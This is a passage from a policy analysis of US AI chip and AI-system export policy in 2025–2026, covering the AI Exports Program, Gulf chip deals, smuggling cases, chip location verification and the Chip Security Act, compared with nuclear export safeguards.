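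On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. The program helps groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad. The order also told agencies to support the sales with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. According to a Federal Register notice that October, the order aims to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology. These goals are mostly about market share, and the order doesn't name anything Washington wants a buyer's government to do in return.

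### What goes into a package

The programme's rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that offers a complete system without having a particular customer in mind. Its package must cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
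2. tools for collecting and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security
5. applications, such as software for hospitals or schools

An American company, called the anchor member, has to lead the consortium and submit the proposal. Foreign companies can join, but members, subcontractors and local partners can't come from China or another "country of concern".

The hardware meets the American-content test if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. That is hard to achieve for a product built around chips from Taiwan. Suppose a package contains $100 million of hardware, with $60 million in chips and $40 million in servers, networking and cooling equipment. If 40 percent of the chips' value and 70 percent of the rest count as American, the American content is $24 million plus $28 million, or $52 million,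 and the hardware passes. If only 35 percent of the chips' value counts, the total is $49 million and the hardware fails. The result could depend on how much of Nvidia's design work in California counts as a service related to manufacturing.

Meeting the 51 percent figure creates a presumption in the consortium's favour, but the Commerce Secretary can still approve a package that falls short.

The rules for models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model from a friendly country can also qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports it, but one from a Chinese developer can't.

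In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country. A French developer's models could go into a package for France, but could go into one for Kenya only if the developer were majority American-owned or an American company supported the models. This exception lets Washington sell to governments that want their own companies involved, although it also helps those companies become alternatives to American ones.

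### From 78 applications to 33 packages

Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described the rollout before then as delayed and sometimes confused. The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, the department named the first 33 packages. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

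Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud system and uses both its own models and other companies'. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

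American diplomats offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers from what Commerce calls a menu. A consortium can also get introductions to foreign officials, priority when it applies for export licences, and referrals to government lenders, but it is not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. Rosatom, by contrast, can offer a country a reactor with the Russian state financing 90 percent of the cost.

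A second route opened on 30 November for companies that have already found a specific deal. They need to supply only the layers the deal requires, and customers who choose a pre-set package can also buy just part of it. This should increase sales, since few governments want to buy everything from one team. But it makes the joint threats that Clayton and colleagues describe less useful, because a country that buys only American chips can still get its models and applications elsewhere.

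### What the buyer has to promise

The call for proposals sets conditions for the sellers. It doesn't require a buyer's government to make any commitments, such as limiting military use, rejecting Chinese equipment or accepting inspections. Such terms could still appear in an export licence, a separate agreement between governments or the sales contract.

In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should create a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries and companies, and what they should have to do to earn it. The call for proposals did not create such a status. On its *AI Consortia* web page, the department offers help with deals for "trusted foreign buyers" but doesn't define the term.

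The rules also let the consortium and its customer decide who will own and operate the data centres. That choice strongly affects the supplier's leverage, because a cutoff immediately ends access to rented computing but leaves the customer's own chips running. Both arrangements can qualify as a complete American system.

### The Emirates as a test case

The largest AI sales to partner countries began before the exports programme and outside it. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the Emirates announced plans for a joint 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia chips. G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to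 operate it.

American officials had worried for years about G42's ties to China. By 2024 the company had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and had given up its investments in China, and that April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Gibbons found that nuclear suppliers got the most concessions from their customers before the sale. The same seems to be true here, since G42 had Chinese alternatives and gave them up in the hope of getting American technology.

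The Emirates also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones at home. BIS values Emirati direct investment in the country at more than $1 trillion. This investment can give either side leverage, because Washington can freeze existing assets and the Emirates can withhold money they have promised.

The Commerce Department gave the first big approval that November, authorising the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42. If each chip uses 2 to 3 kilowatts including cooling, 35,000 would need about 70 to 105 megawatts. The first phase of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts, so the approval covered between a third and a half of that phase and at most about a tenth of the full cluster. Approving chips in instalments gives the supplier leverage, because the buyer has reason to behave well until the next approval.

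Washington gave up much of that leverage in July 2026. BIS moved the Emirates into a group of countries made up mostly of close allies, and let the Emirati government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The companies are G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American firms: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. It cited as reasons the Emirates' investments and their help during the American and Israeli attack on Iran that year, so the chips were partly a reward for support already given.

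The exemption covers the Emirati defence ministry and armed forces, whereas American nuclear agreements, including the one the Emirates signed in 2009, forbid any military use of what the United States supplies. The exemption doesn't override American rules about particular uses and users, so shipments to a data centre that serves Chinese companies on a large scale could still need a licence.

Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirates are the only country in their new group outside the multilateral export control regimes. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the change would end the debate inside the administration over these sales. Earlier licences for G42 had been contentious, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. Under a licensing system, officials who opposed a shipment could argue against it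 before it left.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, objected for a different reason. She said the member of the Emirati royal family behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. If officials approve chips partly to benefit the president's business, a threat to cut off supply for security reasons becomes harder to believe.

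Washington did keep one strong form of control over G42 and Core42. Their exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or successfully apply to keep it. The rule doesn't define what becoming a U.S. company would involve. If the change gave American regulators authority over G42 and Core42, the United States could order them to stop serving a customer, as it can already order an American bank to do.

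An expiry date is also easier to use than a threat to cut off a customer, which a government normally has to carry out openly and take the blame for. G42's permission ends unless Washington agrees to continue it, so G42 has to ask for an extension. The chips it has received by then will keep working, however, and the American companies' exemptions have no expiry date.

The number of chips that have arrived is much harder to determine than the number Washington has approved. As late as 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were expected to start operating that year. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. If that works, countries in Africa and Asia could come to depend on computing in Abu Dhabi, which would give the Emirates some of the influence Washington hopes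 to gain.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has ambitions of a similar size but has received less generous terms. Its government-backed company, Humain, got approval for up to 35,000 GB300s on the same day as G42. Hours earlier, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered about 6 percent of its plan. Saudi Arabia did not join the Emirates in the more favourable group in July 2026.

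In October Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy about 27,000 chips in phases, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. That is less than a twentieth of the 600,000. Licences may not be the only reason for the gap, since data centres also need buildings, electricity and paying customers.

Qatar reached its own agreement on 23 November. The agreement allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, and American companies will operate data centres containing up to two thirds of them, according to the Commerce Department (2026).

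| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main local company | G42 | Humain | QAI |
| Chips approved | Up to 35,000 for G42 in 2025, then no licence for listed buyers | Up to 35,000 for Humain | Up to 100,000 for QAI and 200,000 for sites run by American companies |
| American role | OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE | xAI is a partner in a planned 500-megawatt data centre | American companies run up to two thirds of the chips |
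| Progress by late 2026 | First 200 megawatts expected in 2026 | First phase planned for late 2026 | Agreement just signed |

The Commerce Department says the Qatari agreement, like earlier ones in the region, has strict rules on physical access, remote access and checking customers' identities, and that BIS will monitor compliance. Its announcement gives no details of how BIS will do this or what would happen after a breach. These terms mainly protect against smuggling and Chinese use, and don't restrict what Qatar itself does with the chips.

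The old diffusion rule might also have allowed a sale of this size. If QAI's 100,000 chips each have the same TPP as a B200, about 36,000, their total TPP is 3.6 billion. That is more than four times the ordinary limit for a country in the middle group, but less than the roughly 5 billion that a trusted local company could have applied for. The change since 2025 may therefore affect how a buyer like QAI gets chips more than how many it can get. Any company could have read the old rule's requirements and tried to meet them, but Qatar had to negotiate its own deal.

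### Would the companies have sold anyway?

*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. To take an invented example, suppose the programme supports ten sales of $1 billion each, and eight of the buyers would have chosen American suppliers without it. The programme would then have added only $2 billion of exports. It would also have given those eight buyers faster licences without asking for anything in return, when Washington could have sought better security or some other promise.

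The criticism is strongest for chips. A country that wants 100,000 advanced chips has almost no alternative to American suppliers, since Huawei can't meet demand even in China. The criticism is weaker for models and applications, where Chinese companies offer good products at low prices. Poorer countries may also need loans before they can buy anything, so American financing could change their decision. But designation brings only a referral to a lender, so even this benefit is uncertain.

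Commerce does take the problem into account, and considers a proposal stronger if American help could influence a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But it can approve a package for any market, uses no fixed scoring system and sets no limit on the number of packages. The new route for specific deals is even more open to the criticism, because companies have usually found the customer before they apply.

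The administration had made its general case for the programme before Winter-Levy and Tawil published their criticism in June. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". In another of the agency's releases, he said the programme would support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure uses American technology and standards. These statements explain why the government wants exports, but not why Microsoft needs its help to make them. Evidence that customers chose an American package over a Chinese one because of the programme would answer the criticism better, but the first packages are only weeks old and there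 has been no time to collect any.

### How partners insure themselves

Partner countries have reason to worry about their supply even if they never quarrel with Washington. American policy on chip sales to them has changed several times since January 2025. In November 2026 members of Congress were trying to add further chip controls to the annual defence bill. Hancock reports that Gulf governments were also concerned that the turmoil at Nvidia might slow American export approvals.

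A country can respond by owning its computing power. The European Union plans to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. G42, Humain and QAI give their governments a national supplier. Ownership protects a country if an American cloud company suspends its service, but the country would still need American replacements as the chips wore out.

Other buyers spread their orders among several chipmakers. Humain made agreements with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia in 2025. This helps if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but all three companies are American, so it doesn't protect a buyer if the US government cuts off sales. For that, the buyer would have to use some Chinese chips. By the formula for losing a supplier, with σ at 5, raising the Chinese share from 1 percent to 10 percent would reduce the increase in the buyer's costs after an American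 cutoff from 216 percent to 78 percent. But this assumes that the Chinese supplier could expand after the cutoff, and Huawei couldn't do that soon.

Buying from Huawei could also cause the cutoff the buyer fears, as G42 presumably understood when it removed its Chinese equipment. The large Middle Eastern orders of late 2026 have shifted further towards Nvidia. Besides Humain's October plan, Nvidia's partners intend to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). These governments either consider a cutoff unlikely or think falling behind now would be worse.

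Losing access to a model is much easier to guard against. A country can download a Chinese open-weight model for free and build on it or keep it as a backup for a hosted American one. In 2025, researchers in Abu Dhabi based their K2 Think reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen while their government was negotiating for American chips. The case for using a Chinese model became stronger in 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was better than any American open-weight model. An official American package can't include Kimi, but the programme's rules don't stop customers from installing it on the American hardware they buy.

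## Which nuclear conditions could be attached to AI sales

A country that buys an American reactor accepts inspectors, asks permission before reprocessing the fuel and promises not to build a bomb. The AI sales of 2025 and 2026 carried weaker conditions, which mostly applied to companies rather than governments. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe had suggested something closer to the nuclear model in *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. He wanted the United States and its allies, which together control the supply of advanced chips, to regulate their own most advanced AI and share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use measures such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared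 advanced chips to fissile material and wanted governments to keep track of them.

Most of the nuclear conditions have some counterpart in AI, though few of the counterparts are fully in place.

| Nuclear condition | Closest AI equivalent | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Location checks and data-centre audits | Nvidia plans to require its own tool for some buyers; a wider bill is before Congress |
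| Take-back | Leases and supplier-run data centres | American companies will run some Gulf data centres |
| Consent rights | Limits on users and uses | Rules cover many users but few uses |
| No enrichment or reprocessing | Withholding chipmaking machines | China can't buy the best machines; a bill would go further |
| Treaty promise not to build weapons | None | None |

### What happened to chips that nobody tracked

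An export licence depends heavily on paperwork about who is buying the chips and where they will go, and no equivalent of the IAEA counts the chips after delivery.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 involving shell companies, false paperwork and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) describes another case, involving 917 servers. If each server held eight chips as good as an H200, together they had about 7,300 chips and nearly ten times the computing power that the November rule allows a data centre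 to rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, shows how slowly a seller can react. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, after the department's own monitoring raised concerns. Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped because of its inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. He said Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

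An IAEA inspector who can't open a container reports it to an agency whose board can refer the country to the UN Security Council. If Nvidia's own inspectors were refused access, the company could only stop selling, which would lose it revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, describes Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive as undisclosed. That relationship is another reason to want inspectors from outside the company, though Huang denied giving her confidential information.

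Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but still believed that Megaspeed had not diverted any. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation that may show otherwise. Nvidia's defence is that it did not know of any diversion. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government told the company, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

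### How a chip can show where it is

Engineers have several ways to locate a chip. One, listed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, is to build satellite positioning into the chip, but the signal is weak inside a data centre and an owner could fake it. Most proposals therefore rely on measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a chip's location can be checked. A trusted "landmark server" in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at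 least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so its owner could not pass it off as a local one. Delaying the reply would only make the chip look further away.

Location verification would not require new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could add the feature with a modest software update, and cites research indicating that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

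Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no date for the requirement. The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to less than 2 percent of the about 6 million that Epoch AI's figures imply Nvidia will make in 2026.

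Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists several technical limits. Timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. A well-equipped adversary might fake a chip's location. Nvidia says that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports, which leaves out the H200, the chip Washington agreed to let China buy. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on the H100, which is from the same generation as the H200, so the older hardware may be capable of it.

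A location check also can't show who is using the chip. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could still be in their licensed locations.

Human inspectors can fill some of these gaps, and they don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips on its books and the operator has secretly sold 500. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a

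1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 are gone, the same check has a 26 percent chance, and inspectors would need to ask for about 600. Random audits are therefore good at finding large diversions and poor at finding small ones. They also work only if the inspectors choose which boxes to open, which Nvidia apparently could not do at Megaspeed.

### The Chip Security Act

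The Chip Security Act would make tracking a condition of export. Under the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would require exporters to use security measures that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga.

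By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures, and Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but it had not yet voted on this one.

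Nvidia publicly objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. A weakness that lets an American official switch off a chip might let a hacker do it too, and foreign customers would have reason to buy elsewhere. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the text says it doesn't require anything that hinders how a chip works, including a kill switch or a geofence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a version of the bill that went further. Officials would have studied measures such as slowing chips down, and might have made them compulsory within two years.

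In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". They never put it in writing. Nvidia has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although a tool that works for cooperative customers may not stop a determined smuggler.

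Some customers will accept tracking if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new American rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and slowed honest buyers, but that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. Nuclear buyers made a similar choice when they accepted inspectors in return for reactors.

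The government's part looks very small. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences and prepare reports, so exporters would have to do most of the checking, an arrangement closer to nuclear suppliers inspecting their own customers than to IAEA inspections.

Without a kill switch, finding a smuggled chip doesn't stop it from working. IAEA inspections have the same limit, since an inspector can report missing plutonium but can't bring it back. In both cases, the supplier also needs a threat, such as stopping future deliveries.

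### Leases and return clauses

A supplier takes back used reactor fuel because it contains plutonium, but an AI chip loses value as it ages, so a supplier gains little by collecting it after five years. The supplier would want the right to collect the chip early, during a dispute.

A lease could provide that right. In the earlier example, a cutoff makes the buyer lose 49 if supply stops at once and 31 if the buyer keeps chips that last five years. If the chips are leased and the supplier needs a year to get them back, the buyer loses 2 in the first year and 10 in each of the next two, and its total loss is 41. Leasing would therefore restore more than half of the leverage that the supplier loses by selling chips outright.

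The buyer's government could still refuse to let the chips leave. Russia's experience at Bushehr suggests that a signed return clause can go unused for years, and a data centre full of working chips is much more attractive to keep than used fuel. A lease may be enough for a private company in a friendly country, where courts would enforce it, but it would offer little protection against a hostile government.

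Commercial contracts already contain a similar condition. Nvidia can reclaim chips from a neocloud whose data centre falls behind schedule, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The purpose is to get scarce chips into use, and uninstalled chips are easier to take back than installed ones.

A supplier can avoid having to collect the chips by running the data centre itself. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have let exporters meet the tracking requirement this way. An American company or its subsidiary would certify that it had every chip and kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of them. That would have given buyers a reason to choose American operators, since they could avoid location checks on their own equipment. The supplier could also have cut off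 access without moving the chips, at least until the host government used police to take over the site.

### Permission for users and uses

American consent rights over nuclear fuel cover what the buyer does with the fuel and with the plutonium made from it. US rules on chips mostly cover who gets them. A buyer may need permission to resell chips to another country or to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

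Nvidia has added its own conditions. It now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips. It also reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That limit is loose, because a cloud company with revenue of $1 billion could still earn $490 million from Chinese customers. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, that would rent about 18,600 chips for a year. By comparison, the government's November rule requires a licence above about 760 H200s.

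Controlling how buyers use chips is much harder, but the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a collection of American policy proposals, suggests several technical methods. A chip could record how much computing it had done without revealing the customer's data. Suppliers could also sell chips in fixed sets that exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with everything else. This would hinder large training runs, but each set could still run a finished model. The limit would weaken if developers found ways to train with less communication between sets, and it would do little to stop a buyer from running a dangerous model it already had.

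The same collection proposes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a current license from the supplier. The supplier could let the license expire if the buyer broke the rules or moved the chip. This would make a chip much more like reactor fuel. In the earlier example, the buyer's loss from a cutoff would return to 49, or slightly less if the last license had time left.

But offline licensing is close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes and that the Chip Security Act does not require. It would give any buyer that distrusts Washington a strong reason to choose another chip. Beijing was already warning companies in 2025 that American chips were a security risk, and a chip designed to expire would confirm that warning. China is therefore very unlikely to accept the condition that would add most to American leverage over it.

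The closest AI equivalent of consent rights over plutonium would be a right to approve what a buyer does with models it trains on American chips. That right would be almost impossible to enforce, because the buyer can copy a model in minutes and the copy need not contain any record of which chips trained it.

### Withholding the machines

Refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants did more to limit weapons than any other condition on nuclear sales. The nearest equivalent for AI chips is refusing to sell the machines that make them. A country that has chips but can't make more will eventually need a supplier again, much as a country with reactors but no enrichment plant needs one for fuel.

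Washington can't do this alone, because some of the most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The MATCH Act, also due to be added to the defence bill, would restrict sales and servicing of their equipment in China. It would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls.

The servicing rules could matter most. Chipmaking machines need spare parts and visits from specialist engineers, so China still depends on the makers of machines it already owns. It doesn't depend on Nvidia in the same way for chips it has installed. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. This requirement is more useful as leverage than a ban, because Washington could grant or withhold permission depending on what China did.

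The Dutch and Japanese governments would give up more than Washington. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, while Nvidia forecasts almost nothing from China. That gives the allies a reason to refuse, as West Germany had when Washington objected to its sale of an enrichment plant to Brazil. They could also reasonably ask why they should stop selling machines if Washington still licenses H200s. Beijing has denounced the three export measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and the Netherlands and Japan may worry about how it would retaliate.

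In another respect, suppliers have an easier task than nuclear suppliers did. Several countries could sell an enrichment plant in the 1970s, but only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet machines. However, China already has a large chip industry, whereas Brazil had no enrichment plant when West Germany offered it one. Withholding machines can therefore only limit how many chips China makes and how good they are.

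### A promise from the buyer's government

Almost every country has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons or, if it already had them in 1967, not to help others get them. No AI treaty requires a buyer to give up anything comparable. Even the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which accepted security rules for American chips, remain free to train whatever models they like.

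Governments would first have to agree on what to forbid. They could limit the number of operations in a training run, which inspectors could estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. Such a limit would go out of date as better methods reduced the computing needed for a given ability, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not fallen in this way. Suppose a treaty banned runs above 10²⁷ operations, and the computing needed for a given ability halved every year. Three years later, a developer could reach the forbidden ability with 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, an eighth of the limit.

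The third measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, relies on Congress instead of the buyer. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. With nuclear exports, Congress reviews the cooperation agreement but leaves individual shipments mostly to regulators. The proposed ban would make a refusal to sell Blackwells more believable, but it would also prevent the president from offering them in return for a Chinese promise while it lasted.

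### Where AI differs from nuclear energy

The United States mostly sold reactors to allies and to countries it hoped to win over, and it sold none to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Westinghouse won an order for four reactors from China in 2007, but China had had nuclear weapons since 1964 and gained no new weapon from the reactors. The H200 policy, by contrast, offered a main rival something it could use in the contest that worried Washington. Nuclear history is therefore a better guide to selling AI systems to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia than to selling chips to China, because it offers some evidence on how a dependent friend responds to conditions but very little on how an adversary would.

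In the nuclear case, the forbidden steps were easy to separate from the useful ones, and inspectors can usually tell a reactor from a reprocessing plant. An AI inspector who found all 10,000 chips in the right building would still not know whether they were being used to help doctors or to find weaknesses in a power grid. Finding out would mean examining the customer's programs and data, which most companies and every army would refuse. Limiting the number of chips partly avoids this problem, because a buyer with 1,000 chips can do less harm than one with 100,000, but it also limits ordinary use.

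A nuclear supplier could also write terms for 30 years, because the physics of a bomb would stay the same. AI changes much faster. Congress has taken more than 18 months to bring the Chip Security Act close to passage, and in that time Nvidia introduced a new generation of chips. Open-weight models are only about three months behind closed ones, so a condition on access to a particular closed model can lose most of its value before officials finish negotiating it.

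Some of the differences favour the AI supplier. It can check a chip's location every hour without sending anyone, whereas IAEA inspectors have to travel to many of the sites they monitor. Rapid improvement in chips also helps a supplier that stays ahead, because a buyer that wants the newest ones has to come back every year or two, while a reactor customer with several years of fuel in storage can delay its next purchase.
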